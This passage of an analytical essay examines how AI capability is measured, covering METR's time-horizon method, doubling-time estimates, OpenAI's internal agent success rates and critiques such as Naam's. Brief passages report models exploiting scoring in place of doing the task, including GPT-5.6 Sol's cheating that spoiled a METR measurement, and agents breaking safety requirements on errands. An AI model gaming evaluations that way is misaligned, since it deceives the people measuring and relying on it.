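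METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the length is $\sqrt[3]{1\times2\times8} = 2.5$ hours, while the ordinary average would be 3.7. Failed attempts don't count, so a task may look shorter than it is if the slower people fail it. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times testers took to check the task.

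METR next tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures, then runs it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and they rescore those runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step for each model is to fit a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

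$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the model's 50% horizon, $\beta$ is the slope and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the predicted success rate is 50%. The formula closely resembles the ECI's, with $\log_2 h_{50}$ in place of capability and $\log_2 t$ in place of difficulty. But the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. The horizon is therefore expressed in units of time, while the ECI has no unit of its own.

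*The latest AI scaling graph* argues that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. The criticism is fair, because tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was in the middle of that range. A 50% horizon is therefore an average over tasks and a poor guide to whether the model will complete a particular one.

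To measure the pace, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\log_2 h_{50}(d) = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

Here $d$ is the release date in days, $a$ is a constant and $T$ is the doubling time. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, which fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola.

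### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Many uses of a model require it to succeed more than half the time. Since one curve describes all success rates, the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon and the slope. At a success rate of 80%, there are four successes for every failure, so the log-odds are $\ln 4 = 1.386$. Setting $\beta(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)$ equal to that value and solving for $t$ gives

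$$h_{80} = h_{50}\times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

On the original suite, GPT-5 had a slope of about 0.565, so each doubling of task length cut its odds of success by 43%. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, which gives an 80% horizon of $137 \times 2^{-1.386/0.565} = 137 \times 2^{-2.45}$, or 25 minutes. This necessarily matches the 80% horizon reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), because the slope was calculated from the two published horizons.

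Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on that suite. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With GPT-5's slope, the 80% horizon would have been 53 minutes, but Opus 4.5's slope was flatter, at about 0.405. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by 8%. Someone who wanted to delegate half-hour tasks would have noticed little difference.

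METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the long run, so a gap like this probably reflects differences between the two models more than the pace of progress. Extending the same two curves gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring such short times would take a great many tiny tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

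### The record since GPT-4

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, for which METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The value and interval for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the GPT-6 Astra figure, which it relays from The Information's account of METR's latest update.

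| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
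| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added by METR in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | new suite |

The values come from different versions of the measurement. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. METR also moved to new testing software, but when it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, the horizons were nearly identical.

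The new tasks made more of a difference. Although neither model had changed, GPT-4's estimate fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Over the 877 days between their releases, the horizon doubled every 187 days on average under the old edition and every 148 days under the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better.

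In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the corrected January value for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes. The correction probably affected recent models most because they fail so few tasks that the data hardly constrain the top of their curves. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 almost certainly includes the correction, because it dates from two days afterwards and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, found the same interval on METR's page in April.

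A 20% cut is small compared with this growth. The January values imply a doubling time of 93 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. Lowering Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% raises the doubling time to 99 days.

### How the start date changes the doubling time

METR's two editions give six doubling times, depending on the tasks and on the first year in the fit.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer figure |
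|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row is the familiar "seven months", the 131 days are close to "about four months", and the 89 days are just under three months. The top row is the same in both editions partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

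Three models show why the start date matters so much. In the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling. In the eighteen months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 5 to 320 minutes, or six doublings. Starting with GPT-4 gives one doubling every 151 days, and starting with GPT-4o gives one every 93. METR's figures differ because it fits a line through all the frontier models, but they also fall with a later start date, because a fit that begins in 2024 leaves out most of a slow period and puts nearly all its weight on the fast growth that followed.

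So the 89-day doubling time describes recent progress fairly well but is a poor estimate of the long-run rate, and it rests on fewer models and a shorter span of time. Even the estimate for the longer period from 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had estimated from the original suite that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. These figures also show progress speeding up, though less sharply than the table does.

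The fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days raises the number of doublings per year from 2.2 to 2.8, an increase of 26%. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time shortened.

Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate they assume. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

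### When models outgrow the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. If task length doubles every four months, that range covers over a year of progress. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

The intervals are this wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It consistently failed only the other five, which left little evidence of where its ability in long software work ran out. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16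 hours was unreliable. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating spoiled METR's attempt to measure it.

Even below the ceiling, the intervals of adjacent models overlap. GPT-5's estimate of 214 minutes is inside the interval for Opus 4.5, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is inside the interval for GPT-5. The overlap makes the comparison look weaker than it is, because METR calculates the intervals by resampling tasks as well as runs. The intervals therefore show how far a result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but both models faced the same tasks. A suite that happened to be easy would raise both estimates, so much of that error cancels out in a comparison. Testing the difference task by task would be a better way to rank two models, although the exact length of each horizon would stay uncertain.

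Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty somewhat. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original. The new suite therefore provides more evidence about what models can do on long tasks, but slightly less measured evidence about how long those tasks take.

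Guessed task times could distort the trend as well as the latest horizon, because the short tasks that calibrate older models mostly have measured times. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true values, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 6 hours, and the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 would be 103 days instead of 88. Halving the horizon slows the measured pace by only about 15%, because there were more than seven doublings between the two models. The pace over several years is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon.

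### People who are new to the work

METR's contractors are skilled, but they see each task for the first time. A professional who knows the project would usually finish sooner, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long experts need in their ordinary jobs. It suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

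The effect on the trend depends on whether insiders' advantage from familiarity changes with task length. If insiders are always four times as fast, every horizon should be a quarter as long. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the whole line by two doublings but doesn't change its slope. But familiarity may well matter more on longer tasks. If insiders had no advantage on five-minute tasks and were four times as fast on twelve-hour tasks, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 would lengthen from 88 to 122 days. Progress would still be fast, but slower than METR's figure for the period since 2024.

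Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the group of people METR timed was very small and biased, and that the tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

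Much of this criticism is right about how people use the graph. METR also warns against concluding from an eight-hour horizon that AI could automate all jobs. But Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to state what the benchmark shows. A biased group of testers makes the level of the horizons doubtful, but it could explain the roughly ninetyfold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 only if the bias grew enormously with task length. The rise is good evidence that models have quickly become much better at well-specified software work, and much weaker evidence about anything else.

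### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements of the capabilities of public models that matter for speeding up AI research. The report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the second half of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

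METR still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, using both timed attempts and estimates. Estimates matter more as tasks get longer, because having several experts spend weeks on every task would be slow and expensive. So although the new suite removes the 16-hour ceiling, it remains uncertain how long the hardest tasks take people.

Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks about a working week long. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, but Faisal and Newsroom America both say it showed one every four months, which would make the new figure look like a slight acceleration. The new figure falls between the doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it doesn't by itself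 indicate that the pace rose or fell in 2026.

GPT-6 Astra allows a rough test of the older trends. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, and OpenAI released Astra 392 days after GPT-5. If horizons had kept growing from GPT-5's level, Astra's would be 14 hours at the rate since 2019, 28 hours at the rate since 2023 and 77 hours at the rate since 2024. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 112 days, or 3.7 months, which is much faster than the rate since 2019 but slower than the rate since 2024.

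The uncertainty in GPT-5's horizon alone allows a doubling time anywhere from 90 to 169 days, and the two values come from different suites. Still, the ECI suggests a similar pace. It has recently risen 14 to 16 points a year, which at roughly five points per doubling would mean a doubling about every four months. Astra would also have reached Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of 2026 almost four months early.

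### Other fields and work that needs judgment

All of these figures describe work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has also estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons in two fields both double every four months, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is more than two years behind the other.

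As with the ECI, progress may be fastest where a program can check the answers. In its original study, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Similar trends across several well-defined domains therefore don't establish how fast models are improving at work where people disagree about quality.

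METR had begun to test such work before the November update. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

In the November report, models also had to judge arguments and design new evaluations of AI. Both tasks are relevant to automating AI research, which requires deciding which ideas are sound and which experiments are worth running. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

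The same article says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level in evaluation design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". If "the bar" simply means usefulness to METR, these ratings are hard to reconcile with a count of useful designs, which would show no progress. The best designs may have been close to acceptable, but METR's researchers still wouldn't have used them. The count shows that METR can't yet hand this work to a model. The ratings show clear progress within a year and are the better guide to pace, but two verbal grades are too few to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

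Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by MIT Technology Review, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a success rate of only 46% in October on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

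## Checking test results against real work

OpenAI's agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools as needed. Their 46% success rate is compatible with GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week on METR's suite, because the tasks, the judges and the estimates of human time all differ. Still, the contrast shows how risky it is to judge a model's usefulness from a benchmark alone.

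### When a benchmark gain carries over

A higher benchmark score helps in practice only if the tasks people give a model resemble those in the benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a request at work may depend on a company's private code, jobs already running, or a decision nobody wrote down.

A benchmark must also define success clearly, so it hardly tests whether a model can work out what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted. His evidence is anecdotal, but a model with this weakness could still score very well. Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note reporting that many code changes that pass the tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench would not be fit to merge into the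 project.

The human completion times should also come from the people who would otherwise do the work. If an experienced employee can do a benchmark's four-hour task in one hour, a model that completes it saves the employer an hour at most.

Finally, failures must not cost more than the successes save. Suppose a task would take a person $h$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and writing the request and checking the result takes $r$ hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand and loses another $c$ hours to cleaning up. The average saving per task is then

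$$\text{saving} = p\,h - r - (1-p)\,c$$

For a three-hour task with half an hour of instructions and checking, OpenAI's success rates for March and October would give these savings:

| Extra time lost per failure | At 23% success | At 46% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 1 hour | -35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 hours | -81 minutes | -12 minutes |

Doubling the success rate raises the saving almost fivefold in the top row, but in the bottom row it only reduces the loss from delegating. A benchmark gain can therefore help one team a great deal but be useless to another that does similar work and has more to lose from mistakes.

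The most damaging failures are those that look like successes. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. Someone who only glanced at the result could miss such errors, which would add to $c$ without appearing in the success rate.

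The formula also leaves out the price of running the agent. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's figures come from work that its staff gave to agents, so they avoid the problem of artificial tasks. The success rates count only tasks that the agent completed without human intervention.

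| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

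OpenAI explained in September that it judged success with a classifier, itself an AI agent. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November results don't form one series.

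Leaving out uncertain cases can change a result considerably. If 30 of 100 requests succeed, 35 fail and 35 have no clear outcome, the reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Outcomes are probably hardest to establish for open-ended work, where benchmarks are also weakest.

Success rates also depend heavily on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If the overall success rate were 60%, agents would have completed fewer than 30% of the tasks alone. The lower figure is the right one for judging automation, but it understates how useful an agent is to someone willing to steer it.

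OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may also partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If half of all requests were for monitoring training runs and half for serving code, October's agents would succeed on 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of requests, the same agents would succeed on 68%. Such a shift could happen if researchers learned which requests fail and stopped making them. But OpenAI found in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Harder requests would lower the success rate within each band and hide some of the agents' improvement, so it isn't clear whether changes in delegation make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is.

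Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines fit the high success rate on technical questions and are harder to attribute to lenient grading.

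Researchers also say they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence that the agents are useful than of how much time the agents save.

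### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam quantifies the gap between benchmark horizons and real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure is based on a single-period chart that the company released with Gemini 4 Argon.

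To estimate horizons from benchmarks, Naam uses the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. He extrapolates a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. By his estimate, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimates real task lengths by more than 100 times. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

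The benchmark figures in this comparison are predictions. METR's latest measurements allow a rough check, if "a working week" again means a 50% horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 10.7 times. Dividing 40 hours by those ratios would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon between about four and seven hours, or 14 to 27 times Naam's 16 minutes, which is a smaller gap than he calculates but still a large one.

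Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This works against his own argument, but he says the conclusions hardly change. The need for the adjustment still shows a weakness of the 80% threshold. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%, however short the tasks were. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but real requests include whatever a busy researcher types.

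The difference between experts and newcomers could account for much of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times faster. He notes that his gaps, 33 and 41 times, are much larger than that. But dividing them by ten leaves 3.3 and 4.1 times, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If specialists are four times faster, the remaining gap is closer to a year. The correction applies only if OpenAI estimated how long its own experts would need, and its September description refers only to the time "a human" would take.

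### Level and growth rate

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes even a hundredfold gap, since that is only about seven doublings. His case for much slower progress therefore depends on the growth rate. OpenAI's two bands permit a crude estimate of it. Treat them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. The slope $\beta$ is 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, which gives these horizons:

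| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data show rapid progress at 50% success but very little at 80%. October's curve is flatter, so agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was also flatter than GPT-5's on METR's original suite.

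The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because 80% is far outside the success rates in the data. If October's agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, their 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Assuming that 10% of requests in both bands were impossible would raise it to 26 minutes. The October estimate at 50% is less sensitive to such changes, but the March estimate isn't. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been two percentage points higher or lower, the doubling time at 50% would be between about 3.6 and 7 months.

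Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If the mix of requests stayed similar, we can conclude without fitting a curve that the length of task on which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months.

A few months of little growth in the 80% horizon are also a poor guide to later growth. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached only 27 minutes. But Naam's own version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. METR had changed its test suite by then, but that probably explains only a small part of the ninefold rise.

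Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can reliably do with real requests, probably by several times even after correcting for expertise. The evidence that real use is improving much more slowly is weak because it covers one company for a few months. Google's data cover only a single period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

METR and the forecasters had already conceded part of Naam's point. He credits both METR and *AI 2027* with recognising that benchmark times could differ greatly from times in real work. Cotra had written in March that she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

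Unlike Naam, some prominent forecasters were coming to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the researcher Paul Christiano shortened their timelines after METR's investigation at Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. The disagreement with Naam is partly about which evidence to use. These forecasters were responding to signs that AI speeds up AI development, while Naam looks at whether agents complete their tasks.

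### From completed tasks to finished products

Even if AI reliably saves time on individual tasks, people may not finish more work. METR tested the effect on working time in a randomised trial that compared experienced open-source developers' work with and without AI. Models from early 2025 slowed these developers down, but METR's newer data, published in February 2026, suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially.

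METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten five of them by 60% and leave the others unchanged. With AI, all ten would take seven hours, a speed-up of 1.43 times. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would shorten, the study covers only seven tasks, which would take 5.8 hours instead of seven, a speed-up of 1.21 times. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

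Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measures their output. A developer who finishes four tasks in parallel in 90 minutes takes longer on each than a colleague who does one task an hour, but completes 2.7 times as many in the same time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously at peak times. METR is changing its study design and exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

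Completed software is a more demanding measure. In September 2026, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Bottlenecks could produce such a difference. If a release requires coding and other work in sequence, and AI makes only the coding $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

where $f$ is the share of the original time spent on coding. With $s = 2.8$ and $f = 0.36$, the result is 1.3, which matches the two findings. Under those assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because reviewing, testing and deciding what to build would take as long as before. This is an illustration, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Developers may also write code that never belonged in a release.

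OpenAI expects a similar problem in research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

### Estimating the transfer to a particular job

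A team that wants to know how much of a benchmark gain will reach its own work can find out with a modest test:

1. Convert the benchmark gain to log-odds. A rise from 40% to 70% is a gain of 1.25.
2. Draw about 100 recent tasks at random from the team's real work, including the vague ones, and have someone who knows the work estimate how long each would take. Picking suitable tasks by hand would recreate the benchmark's bias.
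3. Run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same harness and the same limit on human help. Let the person who needs the result judge it without knowing which model produced it, and count uncertain outcomes separately.
4. Compare the gains. If success rises from 30% to 45%, the log-odds rise by 0.65, so about half of the benchmark gain has carried over. With two independent samples of 100, the 95% interval for this 15-point rise would run from 2 to 28 points. Using the same tasks for both models usually narrows it.
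5. Calculate the time saved. For a two-hour task with 15 minutes of instructions and checking, and half an hour lost per failure, the old model breaks even and the new one saves about 22 minutes.
6. Track finished work for a few months after the switch. If completed projects increase much less than the time savings imply, find out which step is holding them up before paying for a stronger model.

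## Finding out why the pace changed

Public measures suggest that progress sped up around 2024, and METR's investigation at Anthropic points to a further speedup there since October 2025. How long these changes last depends on what caused them. A new training method gives quick gains while developers still spend little on it, and slower gains later. But if models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, each gain could help produce the next.

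### What each cause predicts

There are five main candidates, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | What we should see if it raised the pace |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Training compute grew faster than before, and pretraining loss fell faster too |
| Better algorithms | Developers got the same results with much less compute |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | The largest gains came on tasks a program can check, with little change in pretraining loss |
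| More staff and spending | Headcount and experiments grew faster before the pace rose |
| AI used to develop AI | The pace rose along with the models' usefulness to researchers, even with other inputs on trend |

A cause that has grown steadily for years can explain steady progress, but it can explain an acceleration only if it started to grow faster or to matter more. METR (2026) pointed out in July that crediting AI with part of the progress also requires estimating what the other inputs contributed. Examples of AI improving an algorithm don't establish how much AI contributed, because people mostly report the successes, and these are hard to compare with human effort.

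### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. "Effective compute" is that factor multiplied by the compute a developer uses. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from about 1.5 to more than 5 times. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about 4 times a year.

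In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this history to particular inventions. The earlier trend implied a gain of about 22,000 times over eleven years, or 2.5 times a year. By testing inventions in small models and adding estimates from the literature, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or 1.5 times a year. Most of the difference came from switching to methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

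A small example shows how scale changes the answer. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ with an old method and $C^{-0.06}$ with a new one, where $C$ is compute, and the two methods do equally well at a small amount $C_0$. To match the new method at $C$, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.06/0.05\,-\,1} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.2}$$

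The factor is 4 when $C$ is a thousand times $C_0$, and 16 when it is a million times $C_0$. The same invention therefore looks four times as valuable in the larger run.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which result they measure. Those based on predicting text miss most of what reinforcement learning adds, while those based on benchmarks include it but also count narrow training for the benchmarks as an algorithmic gain. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate that too. This uncertainty makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether algorithms began to improve faster in a particular year.

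### The faster pace since 2024

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration around 2024. They would explain why it appeared in mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML.

The best-fitting break in Epoch's data was in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. But the test that found it required the slow and fast lines to meet, so it would date the change too early even if reasoning models caused all of it. In Epoch's later analysis, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the older trend and then gained 14 points a year instead of 6. Those two lines cross $4.7/(14-6) = 0.59$ years before September 2024, in about February.

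The term "reasoning model" covers several possible causes, though. Epoch AI notes that developers made several related changes within a few months: they used more reinforcement learning, used more compute on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Testing old and new models with the same limit on reasoning length would help separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning.

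*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows twentyfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share would be 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would reach 100% before the end of the third. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total. If each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount of capability, its yearly contribution would then fall by more than half.

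METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still means almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared in its data by November 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or other gains had made up for it.

### A measure without benchmarks

OpenAI's series of pretraining scores on its own code helps separate these explanations. Nobody has to choose tasks or decide what counts as a correct answer, so the series avoids the bias towards checkable work that affects most benchmarks.

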